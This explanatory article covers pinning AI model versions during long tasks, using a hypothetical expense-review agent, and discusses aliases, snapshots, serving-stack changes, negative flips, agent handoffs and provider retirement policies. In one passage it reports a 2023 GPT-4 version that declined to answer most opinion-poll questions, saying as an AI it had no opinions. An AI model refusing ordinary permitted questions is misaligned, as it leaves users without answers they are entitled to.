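# Pinning model versions in long-running decisions and agent tasks

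## What a model version is and what pinning holds still

Pinning a model version means tying a piece of work to one stated release of an AI model for as long as the work lasts. It mostly concerns organisations that use models over the internet from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running their own. The provider decides which models to offer, when to replace them and when to switch the old ones off. These changes hardly matter for a job that takes an afternoon, but a job that takes three months can easily start on one model and finish on another.

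A hypothetical company sets an AI agent to review its staff's expense claims for twelve weeks, from Monday, August 31 to Friday, November 20, 2026. The agent reads each claim and the photographed receipts, compares them with the company's travel policy, and approves the claim, rejects it or refers it to a person. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list five new models for general use in that period, from Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 to Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five more between September 3 and October 26. On each of those release days, the expense review is an *in-flight task*, meaning a task that has started but not finished when a new version comes out.

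Suppose the agent's requests ask for `chat-latest`, a name that OpenAI keeps pointed at the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. On October 7, the Wednesday of the sixth week, OpenAI moved the name to a newer model. Nobody at the company changed a line of code. Yet a restaurant bill from Tuesday and a near-identical one from Thursday went to different models, and if the older model approved its bill and the newer one refused, the second employee has a complaint that the company can't easily answer. (OpenAI recommends other names for production work and offers this one for trying out improvements in chat, so a careful company would have avoided it. The trouble is that the safe names and the unsafe ones look much alike.)

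### The parts, from weights to agent

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training produces. They determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A *snapshot* is a release of a model with its own identifier and weights that do not change. OpenAI's documentation page for one current model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

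A program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which is a set form for requests. Here are two requests that the expense agent might send, in the programming language Python:

```
client.responses.create(model="gpt-5.6",      # alias
                        instructions=policy, input=claim)

client.responses.create(model="gpt-5.6-sol",  # snapshot
                        instructions=policy, input=claim)
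```

OpenAI routes `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, so requests to either name reach the same model. OpenAI can later point the `gpt-5.6` alias at a different model without any change in the code that sends the requests, while a company that requests `gpt-5.6-sol` decides for itself when to switch. Such changes can be frequent. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek's release notes, that the name `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

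A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot, and only the provider's documentation can settle the question. A date used to mark a snapshot: `gpt-4o` was an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. But Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the Claude 4.6 generation on, the dateless name is itself the snapshot, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` will never point to a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise lists the undated `gpt-6-astra` as the model's only snapshot. A date doesn't prove that a name is fixed, either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people's judgments of models have shifted, classified `bard-jan-24-gemini-pro` as movable because the name belonged to a consumer product. Even specialists are inconsistent about this. Abraham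 and Bucknall use `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage and call that generation's identifiers immutable in another.

The `instructions` in the two requests are the *system prompt*, the standing directions that the model receives before each claim. Here they contain the travel policy and the rules for referring a case to a person. The customer writes these instructions, though a provider can add its own.

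A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *sampling* is how each token is chosen. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score z_i, and sampling code then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the *temperature*. When T is close to zero, the code nearly always picks the highest-scoring token; higher values make it more likely to pick others. Customers used to set T themselves, but they mostly can't on the current OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before it answers.

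The *serving stack* is everything between the request and the weights, including the router that decides where a request goes, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content), the sampling code, the numerical precision of the arithmetic and the hardware. An *agent* is a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a search of past claims or a web browser, and feeds each result into the next call. One expense claim may take dozens of calls. In the plain API, each call specifies the model separately, so an alias can switch models between two steps of the same claim.

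### What can change under an unchanged name

Pinning a model identifier keeps the weights and configuration fixed, because Anthropic promises not to update them for an existing identifier. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

| Layer | A change the expense agent could meet | Does a pinned identifier fix it? |
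|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider points an alias to a new snapshot | Yes |
| Customer's system prompt | The company rewords its travel policy | No; the company has to freeze it |
| Provider's own prompt and settings | A new limit on answer length | Depends on the provider; Anthropic says yes |
| Safety classifiers | A stricter filter blocks a claim for medical costs | No |
| Routing | Requests go to different machines or a different configuration | No |
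| Sampling code | The provider changes how it draws tokens | No |
| Numerical precision and hardware | The host rounds the weights more coarsely to save money | Not by itself |
| Tools | The web tool starts refusing some addresses | No |

Several of these happened during the twelve weeks. On September 25 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, but kept the names `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna`. An expense agent that had adopted GPT-6 Sol on its release day would have read receipts badly for three days and better after the fix. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic's release notes for November 3 list a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, on the output of `claude-sonnet-4-6` and two other models already in service. Output from requests that change the temperature might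 not carry the watermark, which suggests that it works through the sampling code.

Tools also changed. On October 7, Anthropic restricted the page-fetching tool in its hosted agent service to addresses that had already appeared in the session, to guard against data theft. An agent that had been checking a bill by guessing the address of a hotel's price page and fetching it would have started to get errors. Customers can also change tools themselves. Since October 30, OpenAI has let them replace the tools of a running agent session, and some replacements take effect at the next model call.

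Precision is harder to see from outside. To save memory, a host can store the weights with fewer bits per number, which is called *quantization*. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the format for each model. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same model at a precision it did not state. None of the nine model developers in their sample disclosed routing in its API responses. Filters can also differ between services offering the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks. A manager who double-checks an agent's disputed claim in the ChatGPT app may be using a different system, since no provider with both a chatbot and an API told users which snapshot the chatbot used.

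Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that affects behavior and that the provider does not disclose for a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier would be a silent update even if the model's weights stayed the same. OpenAI's image fix was not one, because OpenAI disclosed the version and date.

Running the model in-house gives the user control of the layers but doesn't remove them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that downloaded weights are a fixed version by definition, but that quantization, hardware and software versions can still alter behavior. The user chooses all of these, whereas outsiders studying a hosted model have to look for indirect signs of change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* tracks the length of each frozen model's answers over time, on the reasoning that a new system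 prompt or output limit would usually affect it. This method catches changes in how much a model writes, but it could miss a filter that moved a few borderline claims from "approve" to "refer".

### Same version, same output, same standard

A manager who asks for a "consistent" expense agent may want any of three things, and a pin delivers only one of them outright.

*The same version* means that claims in week one and week twelve go to the same snapshot. The company does this by naming that snapshot in every request, which works for as long as the provider serves it.

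Pinning does not guarantee *the same output for the same input*, which means that a claim sent twice gets the same answer, ideally word for word. Identical requests to a fixed snapshot can produce different outputs because sampling involves chance, and some variation can remain even at a temperature of zero. Abraham and Bucknall write that a temperature of zero or a fixed *seed* (the starting number for the random draws) can reduce variation within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service. A company can get very steady answers from an alias until the alias is moved to a different snapshot.

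*The same standard for like cases* means that two employees with materially the same dinner get the same decision, whoever filed first and however each described it. This is what the employees care about, and an auditor will probably ask about it first. Neither a fixed version nor repeatable output guarantees it, because two like claims are almost never identical inputs. If one employee writes "client dinner" and another writes "meal w/ customer", a perfectly repeatable model could approve the first and reject the second every time. A snapshot that applies the policy inconsistently will keep doing so for all twelve weeks. Two different versions might apply the same standard, and switching between them does no harm if they agree on the cases that matter. The company may even want the standard to change, for example because it raised the meal limit in week five.

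Pinning narrows the possible causes of inconsistent decisions, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. If the version is constant, a difference between Tuesday's decision and Thursday's must come from the claims, the prompt, the tools, the serving stack or chance, and the company can check the first three itself. With an alias, the model could also be the cause, and the company might not know it had changed.

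### The missing pin as a named coding fault

Programmers use the term *code smell* for a habit in source code that is not a bug in itself but tends to cause trouble later. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, December 2025) describes five such habits in software that calls language models. One is "No Model Version Pinning", in which the code names a moving alias where it could name an immutable version. The researchers ran an automatic checker over 200 open-source projects and found this smell in 72 of them, or 36%. Three other smells appeared in more projects, but this one set off the most alerts, 2,472 out of 6,337. The researchers attribute this to copying, because once a project adopts an alias, the same name spreads to many places in its code.

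The full study, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, May 2026), extended the list to nine faults and the sample to 692 projects. The missing pin was now the most widespread fault. It appeared in 381 projects (55%) and accounted for 15,100 alerts, more than half the total. On a sample of hand-labelled files, the checker caught about 86% of the real cases of this fault, and about 87% of its alerts for it were correct.

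The rise from 36% to 55% is not evidence that the habit is spreading, because both the sample and the checker changed. The new sample included projects with as few as three stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the earlier search required more than twenty. The checker also reads one file at a time, so it can misclassify a project that sets its model name in another file. The researchers illustrate the fault with `gpt-4o` and its dated snapshot, but the newest models no longer follow that naming pattern, so a tool that treated a missing date as a missing pin would wrongly flag `claude-sonnet-4-6`. An alias is also the right choice for a hobby project that should always use the latest model. Even with these caveats, leaving the choice of version to the provider looks like a common habit among programmers.

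*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a catalogue of pitfalls in security research, includes a related pitfall called "Model Ambiguity". It recommends that authors identify the exact snapshot by endpoint version, commit identifier or access date, and state the quantization level for open models.

The proposed solution for programmers is to name an immutable version, record it with the other details of each run, and move to a new one only through *change control*, a procedure for proposing, testing, approving and recording a change before anyone uses it. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule at a single point in the code that accepts pinned identifiers and rejects aliases. That would have kept `chat-latest` out of the expense agent before the first claim arrived, but it would not have helped with the image bug, because `gpt-6-sol` was the right name both before and after the fix.

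## What goes wrong when the model is replaced partway through

Plenty of software calls a moving alias without harm. Whether a piece of work needs a pin depends mainly on how its parts relate, which you can test by imagining them in a different order. If the expense agent could take its claims in any order and reach the same decisions, the work is a batch of similar cases, and replacing the model halfway means that early and late claims are judged by different standards. If the order matters because the agent reads what it wrote earlier, the work is a chain of dependent steps, and the new model has to build on plans, notes and partial results that another model wrote.

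Many tasks are partly batch and partly chain. The expense agent judges each claim separately, but it may also keep a running file of notes on hotels and taxi firms. But batches and chains go wrong in different ways, and researchers know far more about batches.

### The same claim on a different date

Suppose the company's staff file 4,000 claims over the twelve weeks, and the model changes after the first 2,000. The old version flags 8% of claims, either rejecting them or referring them to a person, and the new version flags 11%. The number of flagged claims rises from 160 in the first half to 220 in the second, even though the claims in the two halves are alike.

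That rise of 60 leaves out most of what happened. Suppose 5% of claims get a flag only from the new version and 2% only from the old one. The later 2,000 claims then divide like this:

| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version would flag | 120 | 40 |
| Old version would pass | 100 | 1,740 |

For 140 of these claims, the result depends on the date. A hundred were flagged but would not have been a few weeks earlier, and the other forty would have been flagged then but were not.

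Let *b* be the share of claims that only the new version flags and *c* the share that only the old version flags. The flag rate changes by *b* − *c*, but the share of claims with a different result is *b* + *c*. If the flag rate rises from 8% to 11%, anywhere from 60 results (if the new version flags everything the old one did, and more) to 380 (if the two never flag the same claim) could have changed. Even if both versions flagged 8% of claims, each could flag 5% that the other passed. The monthly report would then show no change, although the results of 200 claims would depend on their date. The company has to run both versions on the same claims to learn *b* and *c*.

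### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known measurement of this kind covers models that are long out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts for eight tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They used a temperature of 0.1, which keeps chance variation low.

For the coding task, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and submitted each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. They also asked the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. In one example, the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

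GPT-4's code had improved by June, despite the apparent collapse in the coding result. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the judge couldn't run the result. When Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March. The update would still have broken a company's system if it fed GPT-4's output straight into another program. The same update helped an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its exact matches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often ignored the format that the agent's software required.

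In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the way people read the study. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behavior, which later and cheaper fine-tuning often changes. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a given prompt. They were reviewing the study's first version, which didn't check whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed. It also tested arithmetic by asking whether 500 numbers were prime when all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". The model's habit of guessing had changed, which looked like a loss of skill because the study tested only primes.

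Chen and colleagues later added the code check and 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version labeled nearly all of the numbers composite. Always answering "prime" would score 50%, so the March version was doing more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the easy composites, those with small factors, and this probably explains part of the disagreement.

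The distinction between capability and behavior is sound, but it doesn't weaken the case for a pin. An employee's claim depends on what the model does with it, and an ability the model no longer shows doesn't help her. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can break products built on an API. The study also doesn't conclude that GPT-4 had become worse overall. James Zou, one of its three authors, calls that very difficult to say in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

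The March and June versions were separate snapshots, and OpenAI offered both through its API. The study therefore measured the effect of moving from one snapshot to the other. A customer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept the March weights for as long as OpenAI served it. Later writers sometimes overlook the change of version. For example, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the drop in runnable code came "without any version change".

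For a batch of similar cases, the study's most useful figures are probably those showing how many answers changed between versions. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% differed between the two versions. A company whose two versions give different answers on 7% of claims should therefore check how often one version's answers differ between runs before attributing all 140 differences to the version change.

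### Right before, wrong after

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, sort every case into four groups: both versions right, both wrong, wrong then right (a positive flip), and right then wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases in the last group. Cases where both versions are right or both wrong don't affect the change in accuracy, so

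new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

A small change in accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Meta's Llama 1 with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong, so 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right. About one answer in five switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of 0.17 points. Larger improvements came with fewer new errors. Microsoft's Phi 2 scored eight points above Phi 1.5, and 3.09% of answers went from right to wrong. These were small models, and the researchers trained a task-specific add-on for each version, so the results don't apply directly to a customer who swaps one hosted model for another.

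More recent measurements are closer to the expense review. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared each grade with a person's. They kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the model, using successive releases of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. This setup closely matches the batch case because it applies one written standard to thousands of similar items.

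Under a short grading prompt, the negative flip rate was 28.0% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. It was 5.7% between two releases of Gemini Flash Lite, even though the newer one agreed with people more often overall, and 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the grades that the older model got right, but that can't be right given their accuracy figures. GPT-4o mini matched the human grade on 56% and 60% of items in the two test sets, and GPT-5 mini on 36% and 39%. Accuracy therefore fell by at least 20 percentage points, whereas losing 28% of the older model's correct grades would lower it by at most 17. The 28.0% is consistent with a share of all items, which would mean that GPT-5 mini misgraded roughly half of the items that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

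The instructions mattered as much as the model. With a longer prompt that used a rubric, the same move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised agreement with people from 39% to 45% on one test set. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the negative flip rate was 4.8% with the short prompt and 11.5% with the rubric. A company can't learn from a published study how a model change will affect its own claims, because nobody else has tested its travel policy as a prompt.

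Yu and colleagues also examined why the newer Gemini Flash models went wrong. Under the rubric, a third of the negative flips came from scoring a slightly relevant passage as completely irrelevant. About one in seven came from scoring a passing mention too highly. In nearly a fifth, the model's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted that reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of the models under study, categorized the errors, and the researchers checked 50 cases by hand. For the expense agent, the equivalent of the first error would be a new version rejecting a smudged receipt that the old version would have accepted.

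Some of the smallest rates are probably due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that average agreement hardly changed, but grades on single items can vary even when the average is steady. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes running each item repeatedly to separate real changes from noise.

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tests how well GPT and Claude models judge the quality of software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. Newer generations weren't consistently better at avoiding false alarms here either, although median accuracy rose from 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to 0.74 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were also less predictable from one run to the next.

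In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six pairs of open models to see whether any signal predicts which questions a new version will get wrong after the old version got them right. In one example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 apiece. Qwen 2.5 gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, the total if the weekday classes are counted only once. No single signal worked everywhere. A model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simple sums, while measures of how far the two versions diverged more often helped on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but that works only while somebody still serves it. Their signals also require access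 to the model's internals, which customers of a closed service don't have.

### When the new model inherits the old one's work

Chains go wrong in a different way, because the new model may misread notes the old one left. Suppose that in week two the expense agent looked into Harbour Taxis, found the claims honest, and wrote in its notes, "Harbour Taxis: receipt dates unreliable, checked". A model with the same habits of phrasing would probably read the note as clearing the claims, but its successor might read it as a warning and flag every Harbour Taxis receipt from then on. Neither version would have done so if it had started from scratch. A new release can also come with changed tool descriptions, which alter the agent's next steps even if it reads every note correctly.

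In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) coined that term for the extra effort a successor spends because it wasn't told enough about the work so far. The successor may repeat checks, reread files, undo things that worked, or misjudge what its predecessor was trying to do.

There is little evidence on how much it matters when a model's version changes partway through. The following experiments mostly switch between different companies' models, or between a cheap model and an expensive one. None replaces a model with its next release in the middle of a long agent task, which is what a moving alias does. They show that a handoff can change the result, but not how much harm a routine upgrade does.

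*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching models for the last turn of a conversation. It tried every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests, and compared each result with the second model's result when it wrote the whole conversation. One test adds instructions about format and wording over three turns, and switching changed the success rate there by −8 to +13 points. The other test asks questions about a passage, and the effects stayed within about 4 points. Of the 72 switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect on the passage test and 18 on the instruction test, while chance alone would produce about four on each.

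Some of the switches helped, usually because a weaker model followed a good pattern set by a stronger one. The harm on the passage test seems to have occurred because the second model sometimes relied on what earlier answers had implied instead of checking the passage, which was still available. The pair that most resembles an upgrade is Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by Gemini 3 Flash. The newer model did 1.5 points worse on the passage test and 1 point better on the instruction test than when it worked alone, but neither difference was significant at the 95% level. This is mildly reassuring, although it covers only one turn after the switch.

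The evidence from longer agent runs is less reassuring. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had agents fix 500 real bugs in open-source software and changed the model partway, using 58,000 runs in total. On the tasks that reached a switch, the cheaper Claude model solved 60.7% working alone, and the stronger one solved 79.2%. When the stronger model took over from the cheaper one with the full transcript, the pair solved 69.2%, which closed a little under half of the gap. For a pair of GPT models, the switch closed 36% of the gap.

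The transcript seems to have been part of the trouble. When Ganz and colleagues kept the edited files but removed the transcript, the stronger models did better, recovering 64% of the gap for Claude and 84% for GPT. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, however, it did worse without the transcript. For Claude, dropping the first attempt and starting again with the stronger model cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, while carrying on from the transcript cost $1.61. With the GPT pair, carrying on was cheaper.

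An upgrade usually replaces a weaker model with a stronger one, so the results for stronger successors are the relevant ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the pair in this experiment, are further apart in capability than most neighboring releases, so a routine upgrade would probably lose less. The loss also depends on the kind of task. When the user supplied requirements bit by bit, a stronger Claude successor recovered 86% of the gap, and on web searches a stronger GPT successor recovered 96%.

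The timing of the switch also matters. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3, a strong model, solved 73% of a set of hard programming tasks alone. It solved 62% when a smaller model had done the first 30% of the work, and 50% when the smaller model had done the first 75%, because a later switch left it with more of the smaller model's choices to work with. When a strong model started and the small one finished, a well-timed handoff barely lowered the success rate. Handoffs worked well once a working draft existed, tests had shown what was still wrong and only a narrow repair remained. In one task, the small model took over before the strong model had worked out how the data file stored the horizontal axis, so it fitted peaks in a spectrum on the wrong scale. When the handoff came slightly later, the small model inherited the conversion formula and passed.

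The experiment closest to the case of the expense agent's notes file is in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026). Two small open models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, recorded 48 scripted histories and then answered questions from the records. Qwen answered 47% correctly from its own free-form notes but only 34% from Llama's. Llama answered 38% correctly from its own notes and 48% from Qwen's. Most of the difference arose because Qwen's notes kept more of the needed facts, and rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered none of the lost accuracy. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that models misunderstand each other's notes than it first appears.

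It does suggest a simple protection. When the models filled in records with fixed fields, swapping the writer changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most, although Goyal and Ray had designed the fields for these histories. Separate fields for the firm, the problem, the check and its result would have prevented what went wrong with Harbour Taxis. Keeping the full history also helps. When Qwen rewrote bad notes from it, the reader recovered at least 90% of its normal performance in 34 of 48 cases. Rewriting from the notes alone never achieved this.

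### Equal treatment, and the objection to it

The simplest argument for keeping one version throughout is equal treatment. If two employees submit identical dinner expenses and get different answers, the company owes the one with the worse answer a reason. "We had a newer model by then" is a poor reason, especially if nobody at the company decided to change the standard.

Decisions are also easier to trace when one version made all of them. Without a pin, a log can still record which version made each decision. But if the model is replaced partway through, anyone investigating a complaint has to understand two models, and has fewer past decisions from each to compare with the disputed one.

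Appeals are more awkward if the company hears them by running the claim through the agent again after the model has changed. Of the 160 early claims that the old version flagged, the new version would pass about 40. If everyone appealed, a quarter would win because the model had changed, whatever the merits of their claims. Another 100 early claims that the new version would have flagged would stay approved, because nobody appeals an approval. Running the old version again would mostly repeat the first decision, so a person should hear the appeal. The old version is more useful as evidence of how the decision was made, but only while it is still available. Software developer Vincent Schmalbach notes in *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility* that after a provider retires a snapshot, an organization can still read its archived outputs but can't rerun the model.

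Replacing the model also makes results harder to compare over time. In the example, the flag rate rises from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third, even though the claims haven't changed. A finance director couldn't tell this from the monthly figures, and may well conclude that staff have started padding their expenses.

Keeping the same mistakes can even be useful. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people learn where a model fails and work around it, so a new version that fails in different places can cause trouble even if it fails no more often. An accounts clerk who knows that the agent misreads Japanese receipts will check those, but won't think to check the Portuguese receipts that its successor misreads.

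One obvious objection to keeping the old version is that it repeats its errors. If the 100 later claims that only the new version flags do break the policy, then using the old version for all 4,000 treats everyone the same but lets about 200 bad claims through. Errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If the old version can't read a particular hotel chain's receipts, the staff who stay there lose out every week, and it doesn't help them that their colleagues at the same hotel lose out too.

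This is a serious objection to keeping a version forever, but a weaker one to keeping it for the length of a task. Consistent errors are easier to find and fix, because one search turns up all the claims with the same fault. Instead of freezing the old version or switching halfway, the company can also adopt the new version and rerun the first 2,000 claims, which gives everyone the better standard. This requires extra computing and, more painfully, reopening decisions on money that employees have already received. For a chain, the equivalent is to restart the task, which Ganz and colleagues found could be cheaper anyway.

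Equal treatment matters most when cases compete, as when an agent ranks applicants for a fixed number of grants, because a change of standard moves some applicants ahead of others. It matters less in a search of medical scans for tumors, where an error on one scan doesn't affect the others. There, it is better to switch to a more accurate model halfway through than to keep missing the same kinds of tumors for the sake of consistency.

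### Work that needs no pin

Work doesn't need a pinned model version if nobody will compare its outputs with each other and no later step builds on them, or if something outside the model checks every output. Schmalbach gives creative writing as an example of work that can tolerate different wording. He would use an alias that follows the latest release only where getting new models automatically matters more than stable behavior. A short job that is running when a new version is released is also rarely a problem, if somebody notices and can rerun all of it.

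| Work | Pin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting slogans for an editor to choose from | No | Variety is welcome |
| Translating a memo for a colleague who knows both languages | No | The reader checks it at once |
| Proposing code fixes that must pass a set of tests | Usually not | The tests hold every model to one standard |
| Sorting one afternoon's 300 emails | No | The company can rerun them all |
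| Counting types of complaint each month for a trend chart | Yes | A new version can look like a new trend |
| Reviewing 4,000 expense claims | Yes | Like cases, and employees can appeal |
| Writing an audit report over six weeks from the agent's own notes | Probably | Later steps depend on earlier ones, but the evidence is thinner |

The outside check has to cover every output. An expense review isn't safe on an alias just because a person looks at each flagged claim before anyone loses money. That person would catch many of the mistaken flags among the 100 new ones, but she would never see the 40 claims that the old version would have flagged and the new one passes.

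## What providers promise about a version, and for how long

A company that pins the model version for its expense review depends on the provider to keep the snapshot unchanged and to serve it until the agent has decided the last claim. Providers make different promises on both points, and the promises for the same model can differ between hosts. Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock are cloud services that host models from several developers. Self-hosting means running open weights, which a developer has published for download, on machines the user controls.

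| Provider | How it names a snapshot | What the name doesn't fix | Notice before retirement | Automatic upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | With a date (`gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`) or, on newer models, without one (`gpt-6-astra`) | The serving stack, for example image handling | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialized and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews; less for safety or compliance | Only through an alias |
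| Anthropic | Without a date from Claude 4.6 on, with a date before | Request router, safety classifiers, sampling logic | 60 days, and no retirement before a published earliest date | Only through an alias for an older model |
| Google | A model ID, sometimes with a number (`gemini-2.0-flash-001`) | Routing | Google Cloud lists a retirement date beside the release date; Imagen 4 got about 2 months | Through an auto-updated alias; Google has also announced automatic routing for some models |
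| Microsoft Azure | A model name and version date, inside a deployment that the customer names | Microsoft's content filter | 12 months' availability, then 6 more for existing customers | Depends on the deployment's settings |
| Amazon Bedrock | The developer's name and model ID (`anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6`) | Numerical precision, which AWS doesn't disclose | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | No |
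| Self-hosted open weights | The user's own copy of the files | Precision, software and hardware, all of which the user chooses | None needed | Only if the user sets it up |

### What an identifier fixes

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise. It says the weights and configuration behind an identifier will not change, though the serving stack can. It tells customers who see odd behavior from a stable identifier that a change in the serving infrastructure is the most likely cause. Because such changes are allowed, the promise is hard to test. If the expense agent starts rejecting pharmacy receipts, the company can't tell from the rejections whether the cause is a new classifier, which the promise permits, or new weights, which it rules out.

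Undated Claude names from the 4.6 generation on are snapshots, though Anthropic says people commonly mistake them for aliases that point to the newest version. Even the older alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` pointed only to the most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, never to a later model. Programmers who take `claude-sonnet-4-6` for an alias may waste time looking for a dated name that doesn't exist. Worse, they may expect the name to switch to a newer model automatically, and learn only on the retirement date that it doesn't.

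One snapshot can have different names on different hosts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` in Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, and Bedrock adds a prefix and a suffix. A log of the expense review should record the host along with the model name, because filters, precision and retirement dates can differ between hosts.

The API version needs to be pinned too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. A company that stayed on `claude-sonnet-4-6` but moved to this API version would get errors if its code still set a temperature.

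OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" more loosely. As of August 2026, its *Deprecations* page lists `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` as a model snapshot, even though OpenAI updated the model behind that name, GPT-5.2 Instant, in February to change its response style in both ChatGPT and the API.

DeepSeek has updated its alias `deepseek-chat`, which dates from May 2024, many times. When it moved the alias to the V2.5 model, Abraham and Bucknall note, it kept the old name for backward compatibility. That promises customers that their requests will still work after the change, but not that the new model will approve the same dinners.

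### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Customers have to take all of these promises on trust. Abraham and Bucknall used their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of what providers say an outsider could check. The scorecard has 29 questions in seven areas, such as whether a customer can pin an exact version and whether the provider has a written retirement policy. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models and put four separate questions to seven hosting services.

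One person did the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The rater recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score, making more than 270 entries in all. Where the current documents weren't enough, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. If all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample before accepting the result.

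The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine developers offered identifiers with a version or date, but only five documented an identifier that customers could pin. Two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to link an API response to the published safety evaluation of the model that produced it.

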